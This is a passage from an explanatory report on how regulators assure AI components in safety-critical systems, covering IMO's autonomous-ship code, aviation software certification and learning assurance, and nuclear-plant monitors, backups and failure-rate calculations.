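Many governments lack the expertise to use this discretion well. Delegations told the May session that many developing countries were at an early stage, with limited technical knowledge and few institutions able to oversee autonomous ships. This shortage affects shipping beyond their own coasts, because much of the world fleet sails under the flags of developing states such as Liberia and Panama.

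Many flag states already delegate the certification of conventional ships to classification societies. Doing the same for autonomous ships would give a government access to engineers, but the government would still need enough knowledge to check their work. Delegation also does little to help a port or coastal state that has to judge a visiting ship for itself.

The Cook Islands was concerned about what would happen to seafarers who lose their jobs, particularly those from developing countries. The code sets standards for remote operators but contains no plan for moving seafarers into those jobs or other work.

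### The road to a binding code

IMO plans to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030, with entry into force in 2032, and to add a new SOLAS chapter that gives the code legal force. At the May session, several delegations said these dates appeared unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept the 2030 target for adoption, which it may revisit.

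Before then, IMO plans an "experience-building phase", in which governments and industry report how the voluntary code works in practice. South Korea proposed three stages, modelled on a similar exercise for the ballast water treaty. Japan proposed a standard feedback form with three categories. The industry association One Sea wanted standardised data and strict deadlines, while other participants warned against putting the 2030 target ahead of the quality of the rules. Delegations also asked for attention to data network capacity and the needs of developing countries.

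The voluntary code contains only general provisions on training. IMO will develop guidance during the experience-building phase, and binding standards will come later. Until then, flag states will have to decide for themselves what additional training a qualified ship's officer needs to become a competent remote operator.

In May, the working group ran out of time to discuss a framework for the phase. The Maritime Safety Committee will return to it at its next session, listed in IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)*, so there was no outcome as of 5 December. The working group's draft instructions for that session include a reporting template, specifications for a shared data repository and detailed requests to the IMO bodies that will review the code. If the committee approves a framework then, governments will have about a year to collect comparable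 reports before work on the mandatory code is due to start in 2028. Because few autonomous ships are in service, those reports may contain little evidence about rare but serious failures.

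## Evidence for software that learns

IMO's code calls for reliable software but leaves each flag state to decide what evidence would prove reliability. Aviation regulators decided what evidence to require for conventional software decades ago, so aviation shows most clearly what changes when software learns from data. The safety goal barely changes. US rules require aircraft equipment to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard, and in its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA expects these rules to be adequate for learned components. But the usual proof of compliance depends on a person having designed the software.

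### How conventional software wins approval

Most makers of aircraft software follow DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011. It is not law, but the FAA and EASA accept it as a way of showing compliance. Engineers first ask what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed. The severity of the outcome determines the function's design assurance level, which in turn determines how much evidence the company must produce. For large airliners, the scheme looks like this:

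| Worst effect of failure | Level | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in 1 billion | Every instruction, every decision, and each condition within a decision |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million | Every instruction and every decision |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | Every instruction |
| Minor | D | 1 in 1,000 | No requirement |
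| None | E | No limit | No requirement |

The rates apply to failures of aircraft functions. DO-178C sets no failure rate for software, because a program does not wear out. It fails whenever it receives an input that its designers mishandled, and nobody knows in advance how often that will happen. The standard instead sets objectives for how people write and check the program, 71 at level A and 26 at level D.

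Suppose a company builds an alert that warns pilots when they are landing too fast to stop on the runway. The program calculates the stopping distance from the aircraft's speed, height and position on a stored map. The company writes a requirement for the alert as a whole, divides it into detailed requirements such as a formula for braking distance, and writes code for each one. A reviewer can trace every requirement to its code, and can find functions that nobody asked for by tracing every piece of code back to a requirement.

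The company then tests each requirement while a tool records which parts of the code have run, a measure called structural coverage. If some code never runs, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. Suppose the alert sounds only when the aircraft is below 500 feet and the predicted stopping distance exceeds the remaining runway. At level C, the tests must run every instruction. At level B, they must also make the decision both true and false. At level A, they must show that each condition can change the result on its own. That takes three tests here: one with both conditions true, and two with only one condition true, a different one each time.

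### Where a neural network breaks the chain

Suppose the company replaces the stored map with a camera and a neural network that finds the runway in the image. Engineers can still take the first steps, which are to classify the hazard, assign a level, and require the system to locate the runway's edges to within a stated distance.

According to the FAA, the designer of a learned component cannot turn a requirement such as "find the runway" into detailed requirements that directly describe the component, or show that the detailed requirements together satisfy the original one. The trained network in effect takes the place of the detailed requirements. It may contain thousands of numerical weights, and no reviewer can tell which part of finding the runway a particular weight serves.

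The old methods still work for checking how the network is implemented, because it runs as ordinary multiplication and addition. A reviewer can check that the code and the chip carry out the calculation the company defined. The company can therefore use DO-178C to show that the aircraft runs the network correctly, but not that the network finds runways.

Structural coverage is also a much less useful measure of testing for a neural network. A conventional program handles different situations in different branches of its code, while a network puts every image through much the same arithmetic. A single photograph of a runway might run nearly every instruction, so the company could report almost complete coverage without having tested the system in rain. How the network responds to an image depends on its weights, which a coverage tool doesn't examine.

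A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, reached a similar conclusion. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* is a gap analysis of how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI. The committee was concerned that these standards assume people design software for other people to understand and audit.

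### Why testing cannot fill the gap

An alternative is to demonstrate reliability by flying the system, but this takes a very long time when the acceptable failure rate is very low.

Suppose failures occur at random with a constant rate of r per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, the company needs a test so long that a system with rate r would have only a 5% chance of passing it without a failure:

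e^(−rT) = 0.05, so rT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and T ≈ 3/r.

If the target is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, T, the required test time without a failure, is about 3 billion hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to accumulate that. If one failure occurred during the test, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 billion hours. If the company retrained the network to fix the fault, the earlier hours would no longer be direct evidence about the new version.

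Road transport has a milder version of this problem. Using the same formula, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show that they match the American human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, about the size of Zoox's in July 2026, would need about twelve and a half years of continuous driving at 25 miles per hour. The distance amounts to 11 million hours of driving, so testing to the aviation target would take roughly 270 times as many hours.

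This arithmetic applies equally to conventional software. No company has shown by testing alone that its flight-control program fails less than once in a billion hours. Regulators accept far fewer test hours because the traced requirements, reviews and coverage that DO-178C calls for give them other reasons to trust the program. Many of these reasons do not apply to a learned component at the level where they matter most, and testing is too weak to replace them.

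Simulation can supply many more hours, but someone must then show that the simulator is realistic. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) addresses this problem for an AI-enabled digital model of the airspace in which British controllers handle cruising traffic. The model's developers say they are still building a structured argument, with evidence, that it is accurate enough. They draw on EASA's guidance for the parts that use machine learning.

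Testing becomes practical at lower severity levels. A major failure may happen up to once in 100,000 hours, and showing that a system meets this limit takes about 300,000 hours without such a failure. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours each could accumulate those hours in about a year.

### Learning assurance

EASA proposes replacing the missing part of the chain with learning assurance, a set of checks on the data, the training and the trained model. Confidence still rests on a disciplined process, but that process now covers how the company collected its images as well as how it wrote its code.

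The company first defines the operational design domain. For the runway detector, this might cover approaches from three nautical miles, in daylight, to paved runways, with at least 5 km of visibility. Everything else depends on this definition because it determines which data the company needs. Werner, Christensen and colleagues note in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA's guidelines make such definitions central but explain little about how to produce them.

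The company then needs data requirements. It must show that its images represent the whole domain and that the labels are accurate, and it must keep the final test images separate from the training images. This separation is easy to get wrong. If frames from one landing appear in both sets, the network may do well in the test because it was trained on images of that runway in the same light.

EASA also wants evidence that the data leave no safety gaps within the domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA suggests dividing the domain into small cells and checking the density of data and the stability of the model in each. But eight conditions, such as distance, sun angle and visibility, with ten bands each, produce 100 million cells. By the rule derived above, showing an error rate below 1% in a single cell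 takes about 300 images without an error, so the whole domain would need 30 billion. Engineers can discard impossible combinations and argue that neighbouring cells behave alike, but that argument becomes part of the safety evidence and needs its own support.

Generalisation evidence concerns performance on images the network has not seen. If the network finds the runway in all of 10,000 independent test images, the company can say with 95% confidence that the network misses fewer than 3 in 10,000 under the same conditions. But 10,000 frames from 20 landings are not independent, since each frame looks much like the last. If a camera takes ten pictures a second, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 images would still mean 36 errors an hour. Combining several frames removes isolated errors but does little when low sun blinds the camera for twenty seconds.

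EASA (2026) treats explainability as information about a system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs, at a level of detail suited to the person using it. A pilot may need only a warning that the detector's output is uncertain, while an accident investigator needs the recorded images and the network version. Neither needs an account of what each weight does, so explainability in this sense helps people use and oversee the system but does not restore the broken trace.

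After approval, the company must monitor the detector for declining performance and for conditions that differ from the training data. If an airport installs new runway lights, for instance, the detector may start failing to recognize the runway even though the software has not changed. Monitoring also provides the hours of experience that no company could collect before approval, but it reveals some faults only after passengers have been exposed to them.

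### A collision-avoidance network put to the proof

The neural networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, have come closer than most to the standard of proof that conventional software meets. ACAS Xu belongs to ACAS X, the newest family of airborne collision-avoidance systems, which the FAA cites as an existing use of machine learning. Systems in this family choose their advice from a table of scores computed in advance by weighing risks. The ACAS Xu table took up about 2 gigabytes, more than much aircraft hardware can hold, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate it in less than 3 megabytes.

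In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University tested whether these networks could give dangerous advice. Each network takes five numbers describing the encounter, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. It then scores five possible instructions: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no action. Testing sample inputs can't rule out a bad answer between two samples, so the researchers looked for a mathematical proof covering every input in a range.

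The Reluplex method uses the fact that each of a network's 300 internal nodes either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. Once the state of every node is fixed, the network is a set of linear equations that a computer can solve. There are 2^300 combinations of states, far too many to try one by one, but the program splits a node into its two cases only when it has to and discards whole groups of impossible combinations. Unless it runs out of time, it either proves that the network follows the rule or finds a specific input that breaks it.

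The researchers checked ten properties. They proved that, within the stated range, 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Another property was that if the two aircraft were far apart in height and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network should repeat that advice or give "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input for which the network tested did neither. A third check, on whether a network ever advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large, ran out of time.

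The counterexample is as valuable as the proofs, because ordinary testing could easily have missed it. Later tools perform many of the same checks in seconds. But the proofs cover only individual instructions, and a series of acceptable instructions could still lead to a collision if a sensor is wrong or the other aircraft turns unexpectedly. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, and Kai Jia and Martin Rinard of MIT showed in 2020 that computer rounding can make a network fail on inputs that were verified as safe.

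The method's largest limitation is that it needs a rule to prove. "Directly ahead and approaching" translates into ranges for five numbers, and the original table shows what the network should output. A runway detector has no such table, and nobody can write down which arrangements of a million pixels are runways. A verifier can prove that a slightly darker copy of one image produces the same answer, which is useful evidence of robustness, but it can't prove that the detector recognises every runway in the domain. Formal proof is therefore much better suited to networks that replace a calculation than to those that take over a pilot's visual tasks.

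### EASA's levels and its proposal

EASA began turning its guidance into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports a three-month consultation on guidance covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, whose article 108 links it to aviation law.

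EASA already adjusts its evidence requirements to the severity of a failure, as DO-178C does. It now adds a second scale, based on how much authority the AI has. EASA describes four main levels, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* gives the subdivisions. The landing examples in this table are illustrative.

| Level | What the AI does | Landing example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information with no link to a decision | Sorts recorded landings for later study |
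| 1A | Assists a person | Outlines the runway on the pilot's screen |
| 1B | Helps a person to decide | Recommends abandoning the landing |
| 2A | Cooperates with a person, who oversees its actions | Steers along an approach the pilot has chosen |
| 2B | Collaborates with a person, who oversees its actions | Works out a new approach with the pilot and flies part of it |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but people can override it | Lands the aircraft while someone on the ground can intervene |
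| 3B | Decides and acts, and people cannot override it | Lands the aircraft with no means of intervention |

EASA needs both scales because a system with a low AI level can still fail dangerously. A system that only outlines the runway, for example, has little authority, but if it outlines a taxiway in fog, a pilot who trusts it could have a fatal accident.

The proposal also limits what companies may submit. Halldale quotes EASA as saying it will initially restrict how critical an AI system may be and will not allow systems to keep learning in service. Companies may retrain a network on the ground and install the new version through a controlled change. They must define the operational domain, keep their data traceable and measure performance throughout the system's life.

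The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants tighter limits. It argues in the same article that humans must remain the sole decision-makers, and it warns against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority. This position would exclude much of Level 2 and all of Level 3. The association also considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical work and wants AI certified to the same standards as any other aircraft system.

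If this last demand means the same level of safety, EASA says it agrees. But if it means the same form of proof, including a trace from each requirement to the code, it would rule out all neural networks, even those that outperform the equipment they replace. The association makes a stronger point when it says that an AI system may give invented answers outside its domain without warning the crew. A company should have to show that its system detects this, whatever form the rest of the evidence takes.

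The first proposal is general, so it does not show an avionics company how the new specifications fit the certification rules for its product. A second proposal, for domain-specific rules, is meant to do that. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules consultation on the domain-specific rules for 2026 and a final decision on the general specifications for 2027. Consultation on the remaining areas, such as aerodromes, is due in 2028. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving toward these domain-specific requirements.

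EASA's proposed guidance covers more than its rulemaking does. The rulemaking is based on the second issue of its AI concept paper, from March 2024, which covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue in June that adds reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and Level 3 operations, which may have no human present. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expected no approvals at Levels 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at 3B until 2050.

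The first products are likely to be modest. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected runway-overrun alerts to come first, followed by systems that detect other traffic.

### The American roadmap and the industry standard

The FAA's AI roadmap starts from existing requirements and departs from them only where they prove inadequate. It proposes no separate set of AI rules. For each project, the FAA and the applicant agree in an issue paper on the evidence required, and the FAA can record the result as special conditions, as it does for other novel features. Once several projects have produced similar answers, the FAA plans to turn them into general guidance.

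The FAA prefers to begin with low-risk uses, such as small drones or functions whose failure would be minor. It suggests that level D may be enough for a small drone even where a failure could cause loss of control. A company could therefore use a runway-detection network on a cargo drone years before an airline could use it, and learn from the network's errors at lower risk.

The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in service. Engineers can assess a fixed network before it flies, and the FAA expects every retrained version to go through assurance again. Learning AI has no single version to assess. The FAA treats learning AI as a research topic and suggests that it may need new regulations, an exception to the agency's view that existing regulations are adequate.

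The FAA and EASA describe AI's role differently, and they may also disagree in substance. EASA describes humans and AI as collaborating in a team. The FAA insists on treating AI as a tool that can perform autopilot functions but "cannot be a copilot" and is not accountable for anything. The FAA's wording is better for assigning responsibility because it keeps the duty to prove safety with the designer. EASA's levels are more useful for deciding what a pilot must be able to understand and override, because they distinguish an AI that advises from one that acts.

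The roadmap scheduled the first position papers on specific uses of AI for early 2026 but gave no date for formal advisory circulars. It suggested that internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible between 2027 and 2029.

Both regulators expect to rely on a joint industry standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. Its drafting committee, founded in 2019, defines a "machine learning constituent" that contains one or more models and the data processing they need. New rules apply within the constituent, and existing standards apply to the system and aircraft around it. According to the committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition covers only networks trained offline on labelled examples. Companies may not use it for functions above level C.

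The first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's WG-114 still lists it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Worked examples and supporting information are due by the end of June 2027, so the first companies to use the standard may not have them.

### An extension or a new regime

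Those who think all this merely extends existing assurance can point out that the safety targets, hazard analysis, assurance levels and checks on ordinary code stay in place. The standard's drafters say they do not disturb the existing system of standards, and EASA likewise says its framework builds on established principles such as proportionality and development assurance.

But Halldale also quotes the regulatory team at CAE, a maker of flight simulators, which calls EASA's framework completely new. This view is strongest for the machine learning constituent. A conventional reviewer looks for a design error and expects the company to correct it or justify leaving it in place. The standard's drafters describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A runway detector can qualify even if the company knows it misses some runways and can't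 say exactly which ones, provided the miss rate is low enough and the rest of the system can compensate. This is a different kind of proof and needs reviewers with different expertise. The FAA acknowledges that it cannot rely on its conventional aviation experience and has hired AI specialists.

The aircraft therefore stays under the existing regime, while the learned component falls under a new one. If regulators treated learning assurance as a routine supplement to DO-178C, they might assume that meeting its level A objectives justified as much confidence in a learned component as meeting DO-178C's does in traced code, which nobody has shown. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of an American research project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

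The draft standard's limit at level C reflects this. The committee presents the limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology, but it also falls where testing is still feasible. Testing takes 300,000 hours for a major failure, compared with 30 million for a hazardous one. Above that limit, a company that wants to use a neural network must find other evidence or design the aircraft so that an independent monitor with a simple backup can prevent the network's mistakes from becoming catastrophic.

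## Limiting what an AI component can damage

If nobody can show that a neural network is reliable enough, a designer can still try to make its mistakes harmless by using conventional equipment to limit what the network can do. The existing rules still apply to that equipment. The designer then has to convince the regulator that the equipment works and that the network can do no serious harm within those limits.

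Nuclear power is a good test of this approach because its safety already depends on defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection. A control system keeps the reactor's temperature and pressure steady. A separate protection system shuts the reactor down if a measurement crosses a set limit, emergency cooling removes heat, and a containment building holds in radioactive material if the fuel is damaged. In principle, these layers work the same way whether the original fault was a stuck valve or a bad decision by a neural network.

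### Four regions of risk

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) applies this thinking to AI. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the NRC wrote the paper jointly, and it has no legal force. It divides uses of AI into four regions, according to how much a failure could affect safety or security and how autonomous the AI is. The examples for regions 1 and 2 in this table are illustrative.

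| Region | Role of the AI | Effect of a failure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Informs or assists people | Little or none | Searching old maintenance records |
| 2 | Acts with little or no human involvement | Little or none | Adjusting the heating in an office block |
| 3 | Informs or assists people | Could be serious | Helping to design a safety system |
| 4 | Acts with little or no human involvement | Could be serious | Optimising a reactor's control or protection |

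Regions 3 and 4 differ mainly in the time available for checking. Engineers can spend weeks checking a design that AI helped to produce, but an error they miss could remain in several plants for years. When an AI controls a reactor, there may be no time to check its actions, so either it has to work properly or more robust equipment has to contain its failures. The regulators also state that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail. For now, this makes relying on robust equipment more convincing than relying on the AI to work properly.

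The regulators want each job done with the simplest technology possible, so that engineers can analyse how it might fail. If an ordinary temperature switch is good enough, using a neural network only adds unknown ways to fail. Where AI offers an advantage, they suggest pairing it with the simplest technology that can stop its failures from causing harm.

They also expect redundancy, diversity and separation to remain useful. Redundancy means having more units than the job needs, such as three pumps where one would do. Diversity means using units of different designs, so one flaw cannot disable them all. Separation means keeping the units apart, perhaps in different rooms with different power supplies, so one fire cannot reach them all.

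Redundant AI components add little protection unless they are also diverse, because three copies of a neural network will all make the same mistake. Training each copy on a different subset of the data adds some variety. But the safety consultancy Adelard calls the effect of such changes unpredictable in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026). It considers incomplete requirements and incorrect training data much more significant causes of shared failures. A conventional device that measures something different is usually a better second layer of protection.

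### An adviser in the control room

CNSC, ONR and the NRC give the example of a plant operator that wants an AI system to help control-room staff make decisions. No standard covers such a system, so the operator starts with the closest ones, which deal with control rooms, safety software and classifying equipment by its importance to safety. A gap analysis, like the one the NRC commissioned for its own rules, then shows where those standards do not fit.

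Suppose the adviser recommends a procedure when the water level in a steam generator starts to fall. Control-room standards can help designers present the advice clearly, and software standards can cover the program that runs the network, but neither can show that the advice is right.

The regulators suggest filling this gap with AI techniques that give some confidence in how the system could fail, or with conventional systems to which existing standards fully apply. The operator might restrict the adviser to procedures the plant has already approved and display the ordinary water-level gauge beside its advice. The protection system could still shut down the reactor whatever the adviser recommended.

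With these measures, one piece of bad advice is unlikely to cause a major accident. But it could still lead staff to choose the wrong approved procedure or lose several minutes. The protection system might then have to act when better advice would have avoided the need.

### How a "non-safety" system can affect safety

In the regulators' other example, the AI system has no direct connection to the reactor's safety systems. It analyses maintenance data from a plant's steam turbine to find work the plant could cut. With less maintenance, the turbine stops unexpectedly more often. When it stops, the reactor loses the normal outlet for its heat, and the protection system has to shut the reactor down (a reactor trip).

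Suppose a plant trips once a year, and its protection system fails once in every 100,000 demands. On average, the plant would have one failed shutdown every 100,000 years. If the AI's recommendations lead to three trips a year, the plant would average one failed shutdown about every 33,000 years, even though nobody has changed the protection system.

This is awkward for regulators because a system's safety classification largely determines what evidence they ask for. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* found in 2023 that nuclear plants were using AI only for nonsafety purposes, but the turbine example shows that the "nonsafety" label is less reassuring than it sounds.

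*Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which Adelard wrote for ONR, says that anyone claiming an AI system has no effect on safety functions should provide a tangible argument for non-interference. Frequent failures or false alarms could strain other equipment or staff. For the turbine, the plant operator could set a minimum maintenance schedule that the software cannot reduce, and withdraw the software if trips increase.

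### A simple monitor and a backup

When an AI component controls equipment directly, designers can add a simple monitor, a backup, and a switch between the AI component and the backup. Lui Sha and colleagues developed a well-known version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s.

Suppose a neural network adjusts the flow of cooling water through a heat exchanger to save electricity. A monitor checks the temperature and the requested flow once a second. If the temperature comes within 15 degrees of its limit, or the requested flow is outside an approved range, a switch disconnects the network and a backup controller runs the pumps at a fixed high speed. This wastes electricity, but the monitor and backup need only a little ordinary logic, so engineers can verify them by conventional methods.

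The margin has to allow for delays. Suppose the temperature can rise by 2 degrees a second, up to a second can pass between the monitor's last normal reading and the moment the pumps start to speed up, and the pumps then take four seconds to reach the higher speed. The temperature could rise by 10 degrees before the extra flow arrives, so a margin of 5 degrees would be too small. A very large margin would be safe, but the network would be disconnected so often that it would save little electricity.

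A monitor can check a network's inputs, internal state or outputs. Simple outputs are the easiest to check, because engineers can specify, for example, that a flow must stay between two values. Inputs are harder to check. A monitor can easily check a temperature range, but Adelard points out that deciding automatically whether an image has suitable lighting may be infeasible. Monitors of internal state often rely on the network's own confidence score, which Adelard warns against treating as a probability or using in reliability calculations.

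The limits can be physical. A mechanical stop can prevent a valve from opening too far, and if every position the AI can choose is safe, nothing needs to check whether its choice is correct. A robot in a glovebox, a sealed enclosure for handling hazardous material, is a similar case. The UK's fusion research authority (UKAEA, 2024) described work on a first-of-a-kind safety case for an autonomous glovebox. The three regulators suggest that the risk of such a robot damaging the enclosure may be negligible compared with the benefit of a lower radiation dose for workers.

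Adelard adds that even a random number generator could pass a test that checked only whether all possible outputs were safe. British plants must reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable, so they would also need to show that the AI was preferable to conventional equipment.

### Calculating the combined failure rate

Suppose the cooling network makes a dangerous request once every 1,000 hours, the monitor misses one dangerous request in 1,000, and the backup fails once in 10,000 demands. The system fails dangerously only if the network makes a dangerous request and either the monitor or the backup then fails:

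0.001 × (0.001 + 0.0001) = 0.0000011 per hour

That is 1.1 dangerous failures per million hours, or about one every 104 years of continuous operation. Without the monitor and backup, there would be one about every six weeks. The network's own failure rate is also high enough to check by testing. A trial of about 3,000 hours without a failure would support it, while demonstrating the combined rate by testing alone would take nearly three million hours.

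This calculation assumes that the failures are independent. Suppose that 5% of the network's dangerous requests result from a faulty temperature sensor that the monitor also uses, and that the monitor misses all of them. The rate becomes:

0.001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0011) ≈ 0.000051 per hour

The system now fails dangerously about once every two and a quarter years. Making the monitor ten times better would barely help, because nearly all of these failures bypass it. To make the shared causes contribute no more than all the other causes combined, the designer would need to reduce them to about one in 900 of the network's dangerous requests. Giving the monitor its own sensor would help more than improving its logic.

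Fukushima showed how much a shared cause can matter. The site had several emergency diesel generators, but one tsunami disabled nearly all of them.

False alarms also add risk. If the monitor needlessly disconnects the network once every 100 hours, the backup has to take over each time. If the backup fails once in 10,000 demands, these takeovers add one dangerous failure per million hours, which nearly doubles the original rate.

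The network's failure rate is the least certain number in the calculation. If the network failed ten times as often in conditions unlike those in its trial, the combined rate would also rise tenfold. Adelard leaves the frequency of failures out of its risk ratings because that frequency may be hard to determine for AI.

### What the functional-safety standards say

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, and IEC 61513 is its nuclear counterpart. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels. For a function that operates continuously, level 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and level 4 fewer than one per 100 million hours. The cooling system would meet the level 1 requirement if its failures were independent, but not with the shared sensor.

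The 2010 edition lists AI as a technique for correcting faults while a system runs, and marks it "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4. A company may still use the technique if it documents its reasons and the assessor agrees. The entry covers only AI that corrects faults in a safety system, so it does not apply to a neural network that reads radiographs.

The methods the standard does recommend are a bigger obstacle. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, explains that AI methods are very different from those in conventional safety standards. Companies therefore need other safety arguments. A monitor and backup can provide one because engineers can develop both by conventional methods.

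ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, gives guidance on combining AI with functional safety but sets no requirements. It divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. They are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify other methods that provide the necessary properties. No adequate set of methods is known for Class III. The report also classifies AI by how a safety system uses it, as this simplified table shows with examples.

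| Usage level | Connection to safety | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of a safety-related system in operation | Decides when to shut down a reactor |
| B | Used only to develop a safety-related system | Helps to write protection software |
| C | Outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Recommends less turbine maintenance |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Analyses copied data on an isolated computer |

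Level C gives the turbine software its own category, which a simple division between safety and nonsafety systems does not. UKAEA warns against combining an advanced technology class with an advanced usage level. Under that advice, a Class III network might analyse copied data but should not decide when to shut down a reactor. ISO/IEC TR 5469 also covers switching to another system when a problem appears, and supervision functions that keep an AI component within limits.

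### Nuclear uses and trials in 2025 and 2026

Most AI in the nuclear industry still assists staff, like the new virtual assistants in American plants. Verma and Williams give the example of ChatOPG, which Ontario Power Generation developed with Microsoft. They also warn that people in the industry use generative AI to analyse data and write reports without documenting it well. This is a serious problem for the barrier approach, because a plant cannot contain an AI system if it does not know that its staff are using it.

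According to ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), nuclear installations still have few AI systems in operational use, particularly in support of safety-related functions. From September 2025 to March 2026, ONR and other regulators worked with nuclear companies on mock safety cases for using AI to inspect welds and to characterise waste.

In the weld project, one AI component would sort radiographs into those with and without defects, and another would decide which defects needed action. A radiographer would review every film with an actionable defect but only a sample of the cleared ones. The target is the current industry standard of detecting 90% of actionable defects, demonstrated with 95% confidence. Finding every one of 29 independent test defects would be enough to show this.

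The radiographer's review offers limited protection against defects the AI misses. Suppose 20 of 1,000 welds have actionable defects and the AI misses two. A radiographer who checks a random 5% of the cleared films has only about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of the two. The plant's safety would therefore depend heavily on other safeguards, such as pressure tests and leak detection.

In one of the waste projects, AI would pick out particular items from camera images, and a separate gamma detector without AI would check their radioactivity. The detector adds diversity because poor lighting that degrades camera images has no effect on gamma radiation. The AI currently detects about 80% of the items, while the manual process it would replace sends no waste to the wrong place. But if the detector checked only the items the AI had picked out, any item the AI missed would bypass both layers.

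ONR found no fundamental reason why these approaches would be incompatible with existing regulation, which it attributed partly to Britain's goal-based rules. But it emphasised that safety would depend on the detailed designs. It also suggested strict controls at first, which operators could relax as they gain experience. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* reports that an earlier British trial had recommended introducing AI in phases.

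Adelard proposes starting with systems that pose minimal safety risk, then moving to safety-related ones that monitors can contain. Hard-to-monitor systems and safety-critical components would come later. Adelard thinks the British nuclear industry is still at an early stage of the research this requires.

Regulators are also running trials internationally through RegLab, a Nuclear Energy Agency project that runs from March 2025 to September 2027 (Sefta and Smeatham, *International Regulatory Sandbox*, 2025). Its first cycle examined AI that looks for anomalies in live plant data. As in Britain, participants developed a mock safety case, according to *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026).

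According to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, the project concluded that explainable AI would not be sufficient by itself where the safety implications were high, and that defence in depth remained foundational. If software missed a leak, for example, a clear explanation of why it did so would not stop the leak.

### Where barriers fail

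A monitor is much less useful if there is no safe state to switch to. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a reactor that has shut down is safe only while its cooling works. Just after shutdown, radioactive decay still produces about 6% of the reactor's full heat output, or about 180 megawatts in a reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts. The reactors running at Fukushima shut down after the earthquake, but they melted down because the plant could not keep cooling them. If AI manages cooling, its backup has to be able to keep the reactor cool for as long as necessary.

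For many AI tasks, no conventional backup exists. Adelard reasons that if a conventional system could do the same task reliably, the plant would be expected to use it instead of AI. This is less of a problem when AI only improves efficiency, since a fixed pump speed can replace an optimised one. It is a much greater problem when AI interprets images or plans a robot's route. If the AI fails at these tasks, a person usually has to take control and may have little time to understand what has gone wrong.

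A barrier also fails if the monitor cannot detect the hazard. If a weld inspection system misses a crack and outputs "cleared", checking that the output is within limits will not catch the error, because "cleared" is a valid output. Adelard rates the risk of a safety-critical AI component as medium if its failures are detectable and high if they are not. A second, simpler AI model that can veto the first may help, but only with mistakes that the two models do not share. Two models trained on the same mislabelled radiographs may both miss the crack.

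Advice is difficult to contain because it works through people. Adelard generally rates the risk of advisory systems as low, but warns that it could be high if they misled operators about critical decisions. The switch in the cooling system can disconnect a network from the pumps, but it can't correct an operator who has been misled. An operator who expects the software to notice a leak may also check the gauges less often. A safety case that counts the software and the operator as two independent layers is then too optimistic, because the operator may be repeating the software's mistake.

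## Where general AI laws meet sector rules

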